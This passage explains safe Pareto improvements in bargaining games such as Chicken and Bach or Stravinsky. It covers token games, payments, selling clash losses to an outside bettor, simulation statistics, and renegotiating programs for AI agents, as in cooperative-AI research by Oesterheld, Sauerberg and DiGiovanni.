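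This works only if the crash remains bad for both players. If each player got 4 when both wrote "Dare", each would write "Dare" whatever the other did. A player who would have got 5 by winning the original game would then get only 4, so the change would no longer be safe.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) assumes that players ignore any action that is always worse than another, and that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs. The argument does not depend on predicting which outcome the players will reach.

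Learning agents may violate the second assumption. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' tests with Chicken, relabelling one player's actions was enough to change which language model won. Companies with fixed policies could avoid this problem by having each policy choose an action for the original game and using that choice as its token. But they would have to fix the policies first, because a company that knows a crash will cause smaller losses may train a more aggressive agent.

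### Why the concert game is harder to improve

No token game without payments can improve asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Each player's new payoffs must equal mv + b, where v is the old payoff and m is positive. Pareto-optimal outcomes cannot change, because raising one player's payoff there would lower the other's. Meeting at Bach gives (4, 1) and meeting at Stravinsky gives (2, 2), and both are Pareto-optimal. Player 1's rule must therefore leave both 4 and 2 unchanged, which requires m = 1 and b = 0, so none of Player 1's payoffs change. The same is true for Player 2, so the friends still get (0, 0) when they miss each other.

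Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game has no isomorphic replacement if two different Pareto-optimal payoff profiles remain after the players discard dominated actions. This holds even if the players can burn money, or commit to destroying some of their own payoff. The result rules out such an improvement in every two-player bargaining problem whose efficient equilibria involve no randomising, because those equilibria survive the removal of dominated actions. The friends couldn't agree on one outcome either, because a safe outcome would have to give Player 1 at least 4 and Player 2 at least 2.

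The theorem does not apply to Chicken with Concede because lotteries between (8, 0) and (1, 5) can beat (5, 1) and (3, 3). In the reduced game, (1, 5) is then the only Pareto-optimal profile. But without payments only Player 2 could gain, and the crash would improve to (-9, -5) at best. Reaching that profile would require burning money, because Player 1 must stay at -9 while Player 2 does better.

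If agents can pay each other, more improvements are possible, because they can replace any outcome that doesn't have the largest total payoff with one that is better for everyone. In the concert game, only Bach, with a total of 5, can't be improved this way.

| What the friends choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
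| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

If both write "Stravinsky", they go to Bach and Player 1 pays Player 2 one unit. If they write different concerts, they draw lots, with a 40% chance of going to Bach together and a 60% chance of staying apart, and Player 2 gives her gain to Player 1.

Only Player 1 benefits. When some of the remaining outcomes already have the largest possible total, an improvement exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all the outcomes with that total, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest, and the player has at least one other payoff. Player 1 meets these conditions because 4 is his highest payoff. Player 2 does not, because her payoff of 1 at Bach lies between her other payoffs of 0 and 2. Any straight-line mapping from old payoffs to new ones that keeps 1 fixed and raises either of those payoffs would lower the other.

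In the equilibrium where both friends randomise, Player 1's average rises from 4/3 to 8/3, while Player 2's stays at 2/3. She is indifferent to the change if he plays exactly as before, but she does worse if milder clashes make him even slightly more stubborn. He could pay her a fixed fee to agree, but he would then be worse off whenever they would have met at Bach anyway.

Payments don't help in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The two players' payoffs add up to 5 at either concert, so (3, 2) and (2, 3) must both stay fixed, and nothing else can change.

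### Selling the losses to an outsider

The friends could avoid real clashes by always going to Bach and then giving away enough money that their payoffs match those their tokens call for. If they kept the money, they would lose nothing when their tokens clashed, and their incentives would change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore propose that the players sell the right to this money to an "outside bettor" before they play.

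| What the friends write | What they are left with | What the outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "Bach" | 4, 1 | 0 |
| Both write "Stravinsky" | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 5 |

Suppose the outsider expects the friends to randomise as in equilibrium. They would then write different concerts five times in nine and both write "Stravinsky" twice in nine, so the right is worth 3. If the outsider pays 3 and the friends divide it equally, their average payoffs rise from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.83 and 2.17, which add up to 5, the most the game allows.

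Both friends gain from any positive price, whatever the outcome. Only the outsider, who is making an ordinary bet, needs beliefs about how the game will go. The method works in almost every game where the total payoff can vary, including the symmetric concert game.

The sale must not affect how the friends play. Before the sale, they must not commit to strategies that make a clash likely, because doing so could raise the price. They also must not learn the price until they have played, because it would reveal what the outsider expects. The outsider must have no way to influence them, because the outsider profits from failure. If nobody will bet, two groups playing separate games could swap their rights instead.

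The scheme also needs people to be able to transfer payoffs without loss, which is more realistic for a supplier contract than for a dispute over territory. The friends could also argue over the price, since any division of it helps both.

### How often an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff independently between 0 and 1, then calculated which methods could produce a safe Pareto improvement. The last column covers only games in which both players could gain.

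| Method | An improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain | Players prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 35% |
| Giving representatives different payoffs | 6.4% | 0% | 6.4% | 3% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 13.3% | 63% |

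Payments make improvements possible in about five times as many games, but in most of the added games only one player can gain, as in the concert game. Payments also make the players more likely to disagree about which improvement to adopt, because they can shift gains from one player to the other. The 2022 method, which gives representatives different payoffs, rarely causes such disagreements but applies less often.

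These percentages don't indicate how often the methods would help in real negotiations, where payoffs are far from random. Nobody played the games either, so the experiment measures whether an improvement exists if players treat isomorphic games alike, but doesn't test whether they do.

### Programs that renegotiate after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead have each player submit a program that can read the other's code before acting. This lets players make conditional promises, such as cooperating only with an identical program. Bargaining can still fail, because each player may expect the other's program to yield.

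In one example, two AI assistants, each a program submitted by its principal, are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If each principal thinks the other's program will probably give way to a firm demand, each may submit a program that always insists on that principal's favourite slot.

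A renegotiating program contains a default program and a way of improving on bad results.

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, it follows its default.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

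Both assistants could propose slot 3 after a clash, for example. But if they propose different improvements, they face another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

The resulting guarantee is the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff they receive in any Pareto-optimal outcome. It is (1, 1) in the scheduling game and (2, 1) in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, which is what each friend would get by giving way completely.

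Suppose the friends' defaults clash and give (0, 0). Player 1 can safely add every outcome from (2, 1) to (4, 1) to his set, because Player 2 gets exactly 1 in all of them, which is no more than she would get by going to Bach with him. Player 2 can safely add every outcome from (2, 1) to (2, 2) to hers, because Player 1 gets 2 in all of them. The two additions overlap only at (2, 1).

Under Stastny and colleagues' limit, that profile is also the most two unexploitable agents can average when they insist on different concerts. Renegotiation can bring such agents up to the limit, but two flexible agents would still do better.

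The guarantee is more useful when a clash would do more harm. In the house sale, one efficient price gives the buyer no gain and another gives the seller none, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0), the same as no sale. The guarantee protects agents from outcomes worse than complete surrender, such as a ruinous war, but not from missing a deal that would benefit both.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who maximise their expected payoffs will be willing to use such programs, even if their beliefs about each other are wrong. The proof makes several assumptions:

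- The players know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently.
- They can reach a continuous range of outcomes, for example through lotteries.
- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone never leads the selection rule to a worse result for anyone.
- Each player is certain that the other won't punish them for renegotiating or for adding the fallback outcomes.
- A player who is indifferent between two programs uses the one that accepts more outcomes.

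DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players are guaranteed nothing above the minimum. A player who is confident that the other player will accept less may still refuse every compromise, because they might lose their favourite outcome by compromising.

### Does a fallback encourage tougher demands?

A fallback makes holding out more attractive because a player loses less in a clash. Suppose Player 2 can accept a compromise worth 1.5 or hold out for Stravinsky, which is worth 2. If a clash would give her 0, holding out is worthwhile only if Player 1 is more than 75% likely to give way. If the fallback would give her 1 instead, that threshold drops to 50%.

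The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues developed their algorithm, acknowledges that it gives the other player little to lose by demanding more, because it offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates in the required way. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't respond to it by bargaining harder. A player that used the fallback as an excuse to hold out would then lose it. The group thinks this fix is straightforward but has not confirmed it formally.

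The research group describes two conditions an agent could meet to reassure others. Participation independence means making the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence means making the demands the agent would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no fallback. It is still unclear which condition agents would insist on.

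Under these conditions, an agent that refuses to take part could still make tougher demands on agents that take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume this won't happen, but it might if agents judge each other by rough signs, such as whether they ever use safe Pareto improvements, instead of examining each other's full programs.

### Commitments that agents can check

All these methods need credible commitments. A token game fails if a player can ignore the result. A renegotiating program must be able to check how the other program would have behaved in different circumstances, which is hard for neural networks.

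Token games may need less transparency, since Sauerberg and Oesterheld designed them around commitments that others can verify afterwards. A designer could also give an agent a surrogate goal, a new goal that others will threaten instead of what the designer really cares about. Carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal would then leave the real goal unharmed. The other side might only have to verify that the agent has the new goal and full authority to act on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as an open research question.

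Agents that can make binding promises can also commit to incompatible demands. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other's conflicted with it, but an opponent could exploit this by demanding more. A safe Pareto improvement avoids that weakness because an agent can keep its demand and change only what happens after a conflict. But the agent has to allow for that change when it makes the commitment. For example, a developer that strictly forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval might also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available.

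The parties may still disagree about which improvement to use. Renegotiation with sets partly solves this problem by guaranteeing them the Pareto meet minimum even if they agree on nothing better. They must also use the same rule for choosing from the overlap, but this is a smaller problem of pure coordination. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players have no reason to prefer one rule over another, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under either.

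Oesterheld also objects that an improvement on the original game isn't necessarily the best option available. In the concert game with payments, Player 2 might do better by rejecting the token game and bargaining for a share of Player 1's gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach partly addresses this objection, because players can add renegotiation to whatever program they would otherwise choose, including one that bargains over the gain.
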